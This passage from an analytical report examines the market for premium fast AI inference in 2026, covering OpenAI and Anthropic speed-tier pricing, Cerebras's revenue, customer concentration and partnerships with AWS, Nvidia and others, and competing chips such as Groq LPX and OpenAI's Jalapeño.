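OpenAI's Ultrafast is the clearest example of a premium service on Cerebras hardware. According to *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), it began in August as a limited preview that ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the speed of the Standard service. OpenAI did not announce a price. *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* states that capacity was limited and that OpenAI would choose customers partly by how well their work suited the service. The preview therefore shows that some companies wanted faster output, but it does not show how much they would pay for it.

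OpenAI did publish a price for Fast mode, which is slower than Ultrafast. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed for twice the price, or $40 per million output tokens. However, OpenAI guarantees only slightly more than 80 tokens per second. If Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second was 14 times the Standard speed, Standard ran at about 54 tokens per second, so Fast mode customers paid double for a guaranteed speed increase of about 50%.

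In October, OpenAI priced the Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol at $60 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is six times the Standard price for up to eight times the speed, and 120 times the price of output from GPT-6 Luna.

| Service | Speed relative to Standard | Price relative to Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | Up to 2.5× | 2× |
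| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview | Up to 14× | Not announced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 8× | 6× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5×, later about 1.75× | 6× |

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 also cost six times as much as standard mode, for a much smaller gain in speed. It originally produced more than 100 tokens per second, but Xie and colleagues found that it had slowed to about 70 by May, while standard mode still produced 40. They nevertheless believed it had the highest profit margin of any Anthropic product. Their company, SemiAnalysis, spent 80% of its AI budget on fast mode in April, when that budget was running as high as $10 million a year.

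When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis refused to switch to it. This is useful evidence for AWS because it suggests that programmers will accept a somewhat weaker model to get faster output. But the engineers stayed with Claude, which is not among the models AWS named for Cerebras hardware in March. SemiAnalysis is also full of AI enthusiasts, so its spending is a poor guide to an insurance company's.

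Individual subscribers can also pay for faster output. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* that OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month version of its ChatGPT Pro plan at the end of September. It was then the only personal plan with Ultrafast access to GPT-6 Astra. *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), a guide on a Korean programming forum, explains that Ultrafast also uses up a subscriber's monthly allowance faster, so even people on the most expensive plan have to decide which tasks are worth the extra speed.

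In November, OpenAI opened Ultrafast to $200 subscribers, starting with GPT-6.2 Sol (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For businesses, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists Ultrafast at three times the Standard price until 28 February 2027 and six times after that. Wider access could mean that demand is strong and OpenAI has added capacity to meet it, but the temporary discount could equally mean that too few customers were buying at the full price. OpenAI has not published usage figures that would settle this. Sales after February will be more informative than current sales because the discount will have ended.

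Customers who pay a high price for speed won't necessarily buy it from Cerebras. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, writes that Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the speed of Astra's Standard mode. OpenAI's engineers used the company's own models to improve the software that runs on those GPUs. Harris works for Nvidia and has an interest in promoting this result, but OpenAI executives confirm it in the same post. If software can make ordinary GPUs up to eight times as fast for a single user, some customers who now want an SRAM chip may not need one.

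### Whether speed makes people more productive

No one appears to have published an independent study of whether faster output makes programmers more productive or customers less likely to leave a service. Most of the available evidence is statements from people connected to the product. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now sees it finish before he can turn to something else. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, an early customer, told OpenAI that the speed lets developers work with the model in a more focused way.

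Faster output could plausibly help people stay focused. Someone who has to wait two minutes will probably start another task, and then need time to remember where the first one stood. If the answer arrives in ten seconds, they stay with the problem. But this suggests that the benefit has a threshold. Cutting a wait from 20 minutes to five may not help much, because people will switch tasks either way.

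A proper test would randomly assign programmers to fast or standard output from the same model and compare how much working code they finish, over enough weeks for the novelty to wear off. It would also have to count the time they spend checking the code, because if an agent writes code faster than anyone can review it, the delay just moves to the review. AWS could run such a test on its own programmers more easily than almost any other company could.

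Without a study, customers can at least calculate what they pay for each hour of waiting they avoid. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra does the same 50-step task, and each request rereads 96,000 tokens of earlier conversation from the cache, the median length that Xie and colleagues found. Suppose also that the agent adds 100,000 new tokens to the cache over the whole task. At the prices TrustList gives, the Standard service would charge $4.92: $1.92 for rereading the cache, $1.00 for adding to it and $2.00 for the output.

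If the Ultrafast multiple applies to all three items, the task costs $14.76 until the end of February and $29.52 afterward. If the speed rises from 50 to 400 tokens per second, generating the output takes 125 seconds instead of 1,000. The customer would pay about $40 extra for each hour saved at the temporary price and about $100 extra at the full price.

For a programmer who costs an employer $100 an hour, the full price would therefore roughly break even if the programmer would otherwise have sat idle during the wait. If they could have done useful work for half the wait, each hour that Ultrafast actually saves would cost about $200. More than half of the bill in this example comes from rereading and storing the conversation, which faster decode does not improve. Speed would be a much better deal for agents if a seller charged the premium on output alone. AWS has not said how it will price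 its service.

Customers can also save time by choosing a model that writes less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models get better results with fewer output tokens. Halving the tokens halves the generation time and lowers the bill, whereas a faster service raises it. The quality of the work matters even more, because if an agent's work is poor, faster output would only produce the bad result sooner. Keverenge reports that early testers saw GPT-6.2 get stuck in unproductive loops, and that one project ran worse after days of attempted improvements. OpenAI says some testers missed large changes it made in the last days before the launch.

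### Which work justifies the premium

Paying more for faster output is easiest to justify when a person is waiting and the tools respond quickly. Interactive coding often meets both conditions. A programmer may ask for a hundred small changes a day, reading each one before asking for the next, and each needs only a short test or none. The case is weaker for a large project whose test suite takes ten minutes to run.

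In voice applications, faster output matters only for the work a model does before it starts to speak. People speak at about 150 words a minute, and a model that generates 10 tokens per second can keep up with that. But if the model has to write 500 tokens of reasoning first, the caller waits five seconds at 100 tokens per second and less than one second at 750. A phone service that has to work through a complicated insurance claim during the call could need the faster output, while one that looks up an order and reads out a delivery date gains little from paying more for it.

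OpenAI's suggested uses for Ultrafast include diagnosing a failed computer system, spotting suspicious transactions and answering a shopper who is about to leave a website. A late answer loses much of its value in all three cases. If an outage costs a company $1,000 a minute, ending it eight minutes sooner saves $8,000, so even a very high price per token hardly matters. Demand for this kind of work is irregular, so AWS would have to keep enough wafers free for sudden surges or make some customers wait.

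Faster output can be worth the premium for long chains of steps even when nobody is watching, as long as other work depends on the result. OpenAI writes that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast could let them fit several rounds into a day. That would work for experiments in which the model's text generation takes up most of the time. If an experiment includes six hours of training another model, faster text from the agent that launched it won't help much.

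Batch jobs don't justify the premium. A company that needs to classify ten million emails by Friday can spread them over many machines, so the speed of any single answer doesn't matter. Most overnight agents don't need the speed either, since a report finished at 2 a.m. is no more useful than one finished at 6 a.m. to someone who arrives at 9. OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Astra output to such customers at 30% off if they can wait up to two hours, 40% off if they can wait up to eight, and half price through Batch. From March, the same model's output will cost from $20 to $240 per million tokens, depending only on how soon the customer wants it.

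Even Cerebras accepts much of this. Er recommends the standard service for routine tasks that can run in parallel, and fast output for the few problems that deserve a person's full attention. Hock went further, saying that customers now want the most value from each token and get it from the fastest ones, but he gave no figures.

The Cerebras deal can pay off for AWS even if most customers don't want faster output. If only 5% of the tokens AWS sold went through a fast service at six times the usual price, that service would bring in 24% of token revenue. AWS should still limit how many wafers it buys, because the other 95% of tokens would be cheaper to generate on Trainium.

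## Whether the deal widens Cerebras's customer base

Cerebras has more at stake in the deal than AWS does, because Cerebras has earned most of its revenue from a few buyers and could reach many more through AWS. By early December 2026 the deal had given Cerebras a new sales channel, but Cerebras's reported orders did not yet include AWS.

### Two buyers in Abu Dhabi

Two organizations in Abu Dhabi accounted for 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) accounted for 62%, according to Doolpa's *Cerebras Files for Nasdaq IPO Under Ticker CBRS at $22–$25B Valuation* (2026), which cites the company's stock market filing. G42, an AI and cloud company, accounted for 24%, down from 85% the year before, according to PolicyRisk, a site that collects the risks companies disclose in their filings. Applying these percentages to the annual revenue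 totals in Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* gives the approximate amounts.

| Customer | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | $247 million | $122 million |
| MBZUAI | Included in "all others" | $316 million |
| All others | $44 million | $71 million |
| Total | $290 million | $510 million |

G42's spending halved in a year, and Cerebras's revenue grew only because MBZUAI started buying even more. MBZUAI also accounted for 77.9% of Cerebras's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025, or about $39 million. If either buyer had delayed a project, Cerebras would have had little other income to fall back on. The remaining 14% of revenue came from many smaller companies and government bodies, and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* notes that none was big enough to reduce this dependence much.

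Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024, when G42 was still its dominant customer, and later withdrew. It filed again on 17 April 2026, five weeks after the AWS announcement. In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026), Burke asked whether the company could become more than a hardware supplier to government-backed buyers. The AWS deal partly answers that question. Cerebras's *Prospectus Summary* describes AWS as the first hyperscaler to install Cerebras systems in its own data centers, and says the deal will bring "massive distribution." In May, investors bought $6.4 billion of shares at $185 each, in what Cerebras calls the largest stock market debut ever by a chip company.

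### How OpenAI became the main customer

Cerebras already had a much larger customer than AWS. In January, it and OpenAI announced a contract for 750 megawatts with a stated value of more than $10 billion. Cerebras later put the value at more than $20 billion, or about $27 million per megawatt. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, according to Claw Times's summary of a CNBC report. If OpenAI used the whole option, it would reach the 2 gigawatts at which its warrant vests in full.

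At the same price per megawatt, 2 gigawatts would cost OpenAI about $53 billion. The warrant, worth $6.2 billion at the offering price, amounts to a discount of about 12% on that total, or more if Cerebras's shares rose.

With the OpenAI contract, Cerebras has moved from depending on two buyers in Abu Dhabi to depending on OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet earned). MicroVentures, an investment firm, writes that a significant portion of this comes from OpenAI. If the full OpenAI contract counts toward the total, OpenAI's share is more than 80%.

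### What Bedrock adds

Before a bank sends customer records to a new AI supplier, its security team has to review how the supplier handles data and its lawyers have to negotiate a contract, which can take months. Its purchasing department will also want to know whether the supplier is likely to survive, and a young company that gets 86% of its revenue from two customers would have trouble reassuring it.

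On Bedrock, the bank would deal only with AWS, which it has probably already approved. The charges would appear on its existing AWS bill, and its programmers could use the access controls they already have. If Cerebras failed, AWS would still be responsible for the service and could move the model to another chip. The bank would therefore take much less risk on Cerebras than by signing with the company directly.

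Customers could already pay for Cerebras's own cloud service through AWS Marketplace, but because Cerebras ran the service, careful customers still had to review its security and decide whether to trust it with their data. Bedrock removes most of that work, so it should matter most to banks, hospitals and other organizations with strict data rules, and much less to a software startup that can open a Cerebras account in an afternoon.

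Feldman made a similar point on the August earnings call, saying, in 杨's translation, that AWS gives Cerebras worldwide reach through a company that almost every business trusts. He did not estimate how many customers this would bring or name any that were waiting for the Bedrock version.

Cerebras has also won large customers without Bedrock, including the drugmaker GSK, the payments company Block and the design software company Figma. The security company CrowdStrike uses Cerebras systems to run language models that check network traffic as it passes through. Feldman said Cerebras signed six deals of more than $30 million each in the second quarter. Distrust of a young supplier evidently doesn't stop every large buyer, but it may stop many others that don't appear in Cerebras's announcements.

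### Official and "core" revenue

Cerebras reports revenue in two ways, and the difference is large enough to turn a decline into growth. The official figure follows US accounting rules. The "core" figure leaves out pass-through revenue, which is money Cerebras collects from customers for data center costs and pays on with almost no profit. It also adds back the value of customer warrants, which Cerebras deducts from official revenue.

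Suppose a customer pays Cerebras $1,000 and receives computing plus a warrant, a right to buy shares, worth $120. The customer has in effect paid $880 for the computing, so Cerebras can report only $880 of revenue even though it collects $1,000 in cash. Cerebras records the warrant's value as an asset and amortizes it, which means deducting it from revenue gradually as it delivers the computing.

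The table combines the second-quarter results, which also give totals for the first half of the year, with the third-quarter figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Third-quarter pass-through revenue is the amount needed to reconcile the other numbers.

| 2026, in millions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hardware revenue | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
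| Official cloud and other services revenue | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Official total | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Less pass-through revenue | 4.1 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Plus warrant amortization | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Core total | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |

From the first quarter to the second, official revenue fell 7% while core revenue rose 10%. Most of the gap came from warrant deductions, which rose from $2 million to $44 million. The deductions affected hardware revenue even more. It fell 23% from the second quarter of 2025 on the official measure but rose 17% on the core one. Official gross profit on hardware was less than $1 million.

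Press reports disagreed about whether third-quarter revenue beat analysts' forecast of $214.7 million because they used different measures. 24/7 Wall St. compared the forecast with official revenue and wrote that Cerebras narrowly missed it, while Wheatley used core revenue and wrote that Cerebras comfortably beat it. Wheatley's comparison is almost certainly the right one, because Cerebras had told analysts to expect $214 million to $216 million of core revenue.

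Core revenue is the better guide to how much customers are buying, because it is closer to what they pay in cash. But Cerebras's growth with large customers has come partly from giving them warrants, and each new share issued under those warrants leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet, up from $152 million six months earlier. It will deduct the $1.13 billion from future official revenue.

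By both measures, the business is moving toward the cloud. Third-quarter cloud revenue was 265% higher than a year earlier and made up 67% of the official total, while hardware revenue fell 29%. Quarterly hardware sales depend heavily on when large shipments go out, so one weak quarter is little evidence of falling demand.

Cerebras did not disclose OpenAI's share of revenue in its second-quarter results. Bob Komin, its chief financial officer, said most of the growth in core revenue came from the cloud, where OpenAI was expanding its use and other customers were also buying more. If OpenAI buys only cloud services, it provided at most 67% of official revenue in the third quarter. Even at that upper limit, Cerebras would be less dependent on its largest customers than it was in 2025.

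### AWS and the order book

The Bedrock service has not launched, so AWS could hardly have added much to Cerebras's revenue by September. Contracted orders are a better test of whether the deal widens the customer base, and at the end of June, Cerebras's $25.4 billion in remaining performance obligations still included nothing from AWS or any other hyperscaler.

MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that Cerebras reported a newly signed definitive agreement with AWS on 23 June, a week before the end of the quarter. The March term sheet had therefore become a full contract, so the lack of a signed contract does not explain why the deal is absent from Cerebras's total reported orders. Either the contract did not commit AWS to buy enough to affect the total, or AWS's commitment was a lease, which the total excludes. Either way, the agreement had widened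 Cerebras's potential market without adding to its reported orders.

The total grew by $1.5 billion over nine months, to $26.1 billion at the end of September. Cerebras earned $584 million of official revenue in the same period. New contracts from all customers therefore added between $1.5 billion, if none of that revenue came out of earlier obligations, and about $2.1 billion, if all of it did. That is at most about a tenth of the OpenAI contract, and some of it may have come from OpenAI itself.

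Cerebras's forecasts suggest that it doesn't expect much revenue from AWS before 2028. It forecasts core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026 and three times as much in 2027, or about $3.8 billion over the two years. Claw Times reports that Cerebras expected to earn 15% of its end-2025 obligations in the same period, which is about $3.7 billion. Contracts signed before the AWS deal could therefore supply almost all of the forecast revenue. If OpenAI's capacity arrives late, Cerebras would need other customers to make up the difference.

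To provide a tenth of Cerebras's revenue in 2027, AWS would have to pay it about $285 million. At an illustrative price of $750,000 per CS-3, that would buy 380 systems, enough to hold 29 copies of a model the size of Amazon's Ergo. AWS is leasing its first systems, so it would need more than 380 to reach that sum in one year. This seems like a lot for a service that isn't due to open until the first quarter.

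Even so, Feldman expects OpenAI's share of revenue to fall as AWS and other customers grow. On the August call he said revenue from hyperscalers would begin around mid-2027 and increase in 2028 and beyond.

### The partnerships that followed

After the AWS announcement, Cerebras signed several other large partners. Some can buy or rent its machines. Others make chips that work alongside its wafer, so they help Cerebras sell but do not promise any orders.

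| Partner | Announced | Role | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | July 2026 | Supplies GPUs for prefill | In use since November 2026 |
| Oracle | November 2026 | Will offer Cerebras inference in its cloud | 2027 |
| Microsoft | November 2026 | Cloud agreement with few public details | Revenue from the first quarter of 2027 |
| Nvidia | 1 December 2026 | Supplies GPUs and software for prefill | In Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026 |

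AMD promoted its pairing with Cerebras as combining very short delays with high throughput. The pairing appeals to Cerebras because many companies already own GPUs. Feldman argued that these companies could connect Cerebras systems to part of their existing fleet instead of replacing it, and that the higher throughput would bring in customers who care more about price. The fivefold gain Cerebras measured in its own cloud in November supports his argument about price, but it doesn't show that GPU owners will buy wafers. In October, Cerebras also formed a partnership with Gimlet, a startup that runs AI models across chips from several makers.

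Microsoft and Oracle could widen the customer base more because they sell computing to businesses, as AWS does. 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter results, describes a deal with one of the world's three largest cloud providers, presumably Microsoft, with further details due in 2027. 24/7 Wall St. says Cerebras also reported commercial wins with two more hyperscalers. Feldman told CNBC that Microsoft could bring in revenue starting in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Microsoft may therefore start paying Cerebras around the time the Bedrock service opens, even though it signed months after AWS.

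Cerebras's backlog of $26.1 billion at the end of the quarter on 30 September cannot include the Microsoft agreement, which Feldman said on 12 November had been signed about a month earlier. Wheatley suggests that these deals may be small because the backlog rose by only about $1 billion, but that rise does not reflect the size of the Microsoft deal. Cerebras's year-end figure will be the first to include any firm commitment from Microsoft.

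Nvidia is the most surprising partner, because Cerebras has spent years comparing itself with Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia will supply GB300 racks to process prompts, Cerebras's CS-3 systems will generate the output, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate the two. Plans for 2027 include Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. The companies have also published a reference design that other data center operators can follow, and they say the first installations at customers' sites have begun. An operator that has standardized on Nvidia can now add Cerebras systems without leaving Nvidia's software, which removes a common reason for rejecting Cerebras.

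### Whether AWS's endorsement helped

AWS may have made these deals easier to sign. Its engineers examined the technology closely enough to plan a service around it, which could have reassured buyers at other cloud companies. Competition could have had a stronger effect, because once AWS had announced very fast inference, Microsoft and Oracle had to consider what to offer customers who asked for the same thing. Cerebras clearly valued the association, since it featured AWS prominently in its prospectus.

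However, the companies' own explanations do not support this account. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, said agents are driving demand for faster inference. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, said newer models generate more text and carry more context from one step to the next, and that developers benefit from having both kinds of hardware in one system. Neither credited AWS. On the November call, Feldman said he saw an opening for hardware sales because GPUs were expensive and the wait for them was long.

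OpenAI was probably a more persuasive reference customer than AWS. It signed first, committed far more money and ran its own leading models on Cerebras's machines. Feldman said in August that running GPT-5.6 Sol had removed any remaining doubt that the wafer could handle the largest models. Microsoft and Oracle have close business ties with OpenAI and could learn more from its experience than from AWS's, because AWS had not opened its service when they signed.

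Chipmakers had good technical reasons to look for a fast decode partner whatever AWS did. Nvidia had paid billions for a license to Groq's SRAM technology three months before the AWS announcement. AMD had no fast decode chip of its own to sell, so it had an obvious reason to approach Cerebras.

Most of these partnerships would therefore probably have happened without AWS, though Microsoft's and Oracle's might have come later. Cerebras was in talks with other hyperscalers by August, and neither side has said when those talks began. If they began before March, AWS had even less influence.

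Investors still seem to judge Cerebras mainly by its largest customer. The shares were trading below their $185 offering price before the November results, which lifted them by about 18% in after-hours trading. But on 5 December, four days after the Nvidia announcement, Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that a single customer relationship was moving the stock more than any technology partnership. Share prices reflect many things, so this is evidence of doubt about Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is.

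### Where the machines can go

Cerebras's cloud revenue depends on how quickly it can find buildings with enough power. Feldman called data center space a bottleneck for the whole industry, including Cerebras. In August, the company reported having more than 600 megawatts live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and by November the total had reached 700. OpenAI's contract alone is for 750 megawatts. That capacity arrives in stages, so Cerebras doesn't need all of it at once, but it will have little left for other cloud customers.

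Inference gives Cerebras more choice of location than training would. The company can use many medium-sized sites and has found them in the United States, Canada, France, Finland and Norway. But it still has to pay for the machines, and often the building work, before customers pay for the output. In the first half of 2026, it spent $549 million on property and equipment, three times as much as a year earlier. Wheatley reports that Cerebras is considering new ways to finance its expansion, even though it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

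This shortage of data center space makes the AWS deal more valuable than its size suggests. AWS will put the CS-3 systems in its own data centers, so they won't take up space that Cerebras needs for OpenAI. Manufacturing is less of a constraint, because Cerebras expects to increase its factory capacity more than tenfold in 2026 and its chips don't use HBM or the most advanced production lines, which are both in short supply. Within a year, Cerebras could build more machines than it has room to run, and AWS, Microsoft and Oracle have some of the largest data centers in the world.

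When Cerebras leases machines to AWS, it has to pay to build them up front and recover the money over time, as it does in its cloud business. A sale would bring in the cash at once, so it would help Cerebras if AWS used its options to buy hardware.

### Who owns the customer

The deal gives Cerebras one new customer, AWS, however many companies use Cerebras's chips through Bedrock. AWS will set the price, bill those companies and pay Cerebras, and it will know who uses the service and for what. In its August results, Cerebras named AWS alongside OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI in a warning about its dependence on a limited number of significant customers. If the Bedrock service succeeds, it will bring Cerebras many new users but could also make it dependent on another large buyer.

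According to Sacra's *Cerebras Threatened by Hyperscaler Recentralization*, the cloud company has the upper hand because customers become loyal to its programming interface rather than to the chip behind it. A Bedrock customer would therefore be unlikely to follow Cerebras elsewhere if AWS stopped using its machines.

Cerebras is trying to avoid relying on any one route to customers. Feldman said in November that it sells hardware directly, runs its own cloud and works through other companies' clouds. Working with Microsoft and Oracle as well as AWS should strengthen its position in negotiations with each. But these routes can compete for the same customers. A customer might try fast output on Bedrock and then ask Cerebras for a lower price, or move its Cerebras account to AWS to simplify its bills, and neither change would bring Cerebras a new user.

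Selling through others may not lower Cerebras's margin much, but it could bring in far less revenue. In the second quarter, the core gross margin was 39% on hardware and 42% on cloud services. However, a CS-3 that produces premium-priced tokens for several years may earn far more in Cerebras's own cloud than Cerebras could charge AWS for it, and AWS would keep the difference.

Most of these partners can also compete with Cerebras. AWS already has Trainium3SR, Microsoft designs its own AI chips, and Nvidia has Groq's technology. Oracle has mostly rented out other companies' chips, so it is less likely to replace Cerebras with its own chip. By working with Cerebras, the others learn which customers pay for speed and how much, which they can use to plan their next products.

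The Nvidia design also leaves Cerebras with more of the risk. If customers stop paying for speed, an operator can use its Nvidia GPUs for other work but has few other uses for the wafers, so it would cut its Cerebras orders first.

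## Where AWS stands against other sellers of fast inference

As of December 2026, companies can buy very fast output directly from OpenAI or from Cerebras's own cloud. AWS has one fast system in limited preview and another that hasn't launched. Microsoft and Oracle plan to offer Cerebras's machines in 2027.

### What customers can buy in December 2026

| Seller | Hardware | Models | Output speed (tokens per second) | Status |
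|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Trainium3 | Ergo | About 400 | Released 1 December |
| AWS | Trainium3SR | Ergo, with others planned | Up to 2,200 | Limited preview |
| AWS | Trainium3 and CS-3 | Nova and open-weight models | Not public | Due in the first quarter of 2027 |
| OpenAI | CS-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | Limited preview from August |
| OpenAI | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | About 375 | On sale |
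| Cerebras's own cloud | CS-3 and AMD GPUs | GPT-OSS-120B | About 3,000 | On sale |
| Microsoft | Cerebras systems | Not public | Not public | Agreement signed, details due in 2027 |
| Oracle | Cerebras systems | Not public | Not public | Planned for 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | Gemini | No comparable figure | On sale |
| Fireworks | GPUs | Open-weight models | Varies by model | On sale |

Most of these speeds come from the companies that sell the service, but the figure for Astra is an estimate from two sources. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47 tokens per second, with a wait of 3.4 seconds before the answer begins. Harris puts Ultrafast at up to eight times the Standard speed. If Ultrafast doesn't shorten the wait, a 1,000-token answer takes about 6 seconds instead of 25, so the customer gets the full answer only about four times as fast.

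Cerebras has advertised about 3,000 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B since OpenAI released the model in August 2025. Talpade wrote that output speed did not fall when prefill moved to AMD's GPUs in November, so the figure should still be roughly right.

Microsoft and Google already sell AI models at ordinary speeds, including some of the same models as AWS. Fireworks, a startup that runs open-weight models on GPUs, competes more directly with the AWS–Cerebras plan, which also includes open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and try to run them faster than rivals do, so AWS will face more competition on them than it would on a model that few companies are allowed to sell.

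The table can't be used to rank the sellers, because almost every row has a different model. A small model runs faster than a large one on the same chip, and OpenAI does not disclose how large Sol and Astra are. A seller can also reach a higher speed by serving fewer people at once, and none of these figures comes with the number of users being served.

### Nvidia's Groq system

Nvidia's product for very fast output is the Groq 3 LPX, which grew out of its license for Groq's SRAM technology. The license cost $17 billion or $20 billion, depending on the report. The system entered full production on 24 August (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*).

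Each Groq chip is far smaller than a wafer and holds much less SRAM, so a large model needs many of them. Delays between chips could cancel out much of the benefit of fast memory. Groq shortens these delays with deterministic execution, in which software sets the exact time of every operation and data transfer in advance, so chips don't have to check whether data has arrived. *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* (Peddie, 2026) connects this approach with interactive agents.

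Nvidia also splits the work differently from AWS and Cerebras. In the March design, Trainium processes the prompt and makes a single transfer of the KV cache to the CS-3, which does the decoding. In the system Nvidia presented the same month, the GPUs process the prompt and then share the decoding with Groq chips. Each layer of a language model has two main parts: attention, which reads the KV cache, and the feed-forward part, which applies most of the weights and includes the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. During decoding, Nvidia's Rubin GPUs keep the cache in their HBM and handle attention, while the Groq chips hold the feed-forward weights in SRAM and apply them.

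This arrangement eases the wafer's worst problem, its shortage of memory. In Nvidia's design, the 33 GB cache from the Llama 3 70B example would stay on the GPUs and use no SRAM.

The drawback is that the two kinds of chip must communicate constantly. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, they would have to hand work over 160 times per token, once in each direction for every layer. Each handover carries only about 16 kilobytes, but the delays add up. If each took 1.5 microseconds, they would add 0.24 milliseconds per token and limit output to about 4,200 tokens per second, even if everything else took no time. The AWS–Cerebras design makes one much larger transfer per customer message.

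Nvidia has published an impressive result for LPX, though on a model that is small by current standards. 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026), a Chinese news report, says LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, in a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's 100,000-token context makes it more realistic than a test with a short prompt, because it is close to the median of 96,000 that Xie and colleagues found for coding agents. Nvidia also claims that LPX responds up to four times as fast as recent competing platforms on work such as agentic coding.

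The GPUs in the system have improved too, by amounts that depend on the test. 凤凰网 reports that a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a gain of 5.4 times over the slightly older GB200, and Matt Garman claimed two and a half times the inference performance of GB300 for AWS's new Vera Rubin servers. The 30-times figure probably comes from a high output speed at which the older chips could serve very few users. A newer chip with a higher maximum speed can look many times better at that speed and only a few times better at lower ones.

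Nvidia is making LPX in volume, but it is less clear which clouds already rent it out. AWS doesn't appear to be one of them. It began renting out Vera Rubin GPUs on 1 December, so it has half of the hardware that Nvidia's design needs, and it could add LPX, the other half, through its large Nvidia orders. But that day it chose to show its own fast system, Trainium3SR. If AWS added LPX, it would have a third way to offer fast output and less reason to expand the Cerebras service.

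Nvidia now has a second way to sell fast inference, through a partnership with Cerebras. The partnership is for what Nvidia calls "the premium range of the inference market", where LPX also competes. Nvidia may expect more demand than LPX can meet, or it may prefer to sell the GPUs for prefill whichever company supplies the decode chip. The effect on AWS is the same in both cases, because Nvidia can offer any cloud company a fast system with either decode chip.

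### Google's and OpenAI's own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which use HBM. In the November tests, Chen and colleagues found that TPUs, like Trainium3, matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token. But cost per token at ordinary speeds is a poor guide to how fast a TPU can serve one person. Google may be able to run a Gemini model very fast if it gives each customer enough chips. We can't compare TPUs with LPX, the CS-3 or Trainium3SR on speed without a single-user figure for a model that others also run.

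The evidence on OpenAI's chip is better. OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño with the chipmaker Broadcom in June and presented its first results in August. Shan, Xie and Nanos watched OpenAI's engineers run some of the tests. With a single user, Jalapeño generated more than 700 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, and about 1,400 on GPT-OSS.

Jalapeño did this with HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and no SRAM decode chip. In these tests it handled both prefill and decode. It generated one token at a time, so the drafting technique that many operators use to produce several tokens per pass could raise its speed further. Free Press Journal's *We Made A Chip And It Is Fast* reports latency up to 3.6 times lower and up to 1.9 times as much work per watt across three open-weight models. These results count against the argument that fast output always requires a second kind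 of chip. At 700 tokens per second, one well-designed HBM chip may be enough, and the case for pairing two chips then depends on needing speeds of 2,000 or more, or on serving many people at several hundred each.

Shan and colleagues caution that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although the visitors confirmed several runs in person, and that the tests used single requests rather than the long, repeated exchanges of real coding agents. They also think Nvidia's Rubin, which also uses HBM4, is a fairer rival than the Blackwell chips in the comparison. They add that serving one user at a time is the most expensive way to run any chip, so OpenAI may not be able to sell 700 tokens per second at a reasonable price.

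In August, OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño and planned to put the chip into its own data centers by the end of the year. For now, the chip matters more to Cerebras than to AWS, because OpenAI is Cerebras's largest customer and could move some fast output to Jalapeño. OpenAI counts nine months from design to production, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to the final design. By either count, a large AI company can now design an inference chip in about as long as AWS's first lease with Cerebras will last.

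### Comparing speeds on different models

A rough way to compare speeds on different models is to multiply output speed by the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The result is the number of parameters the system has to read per second to serve one user.

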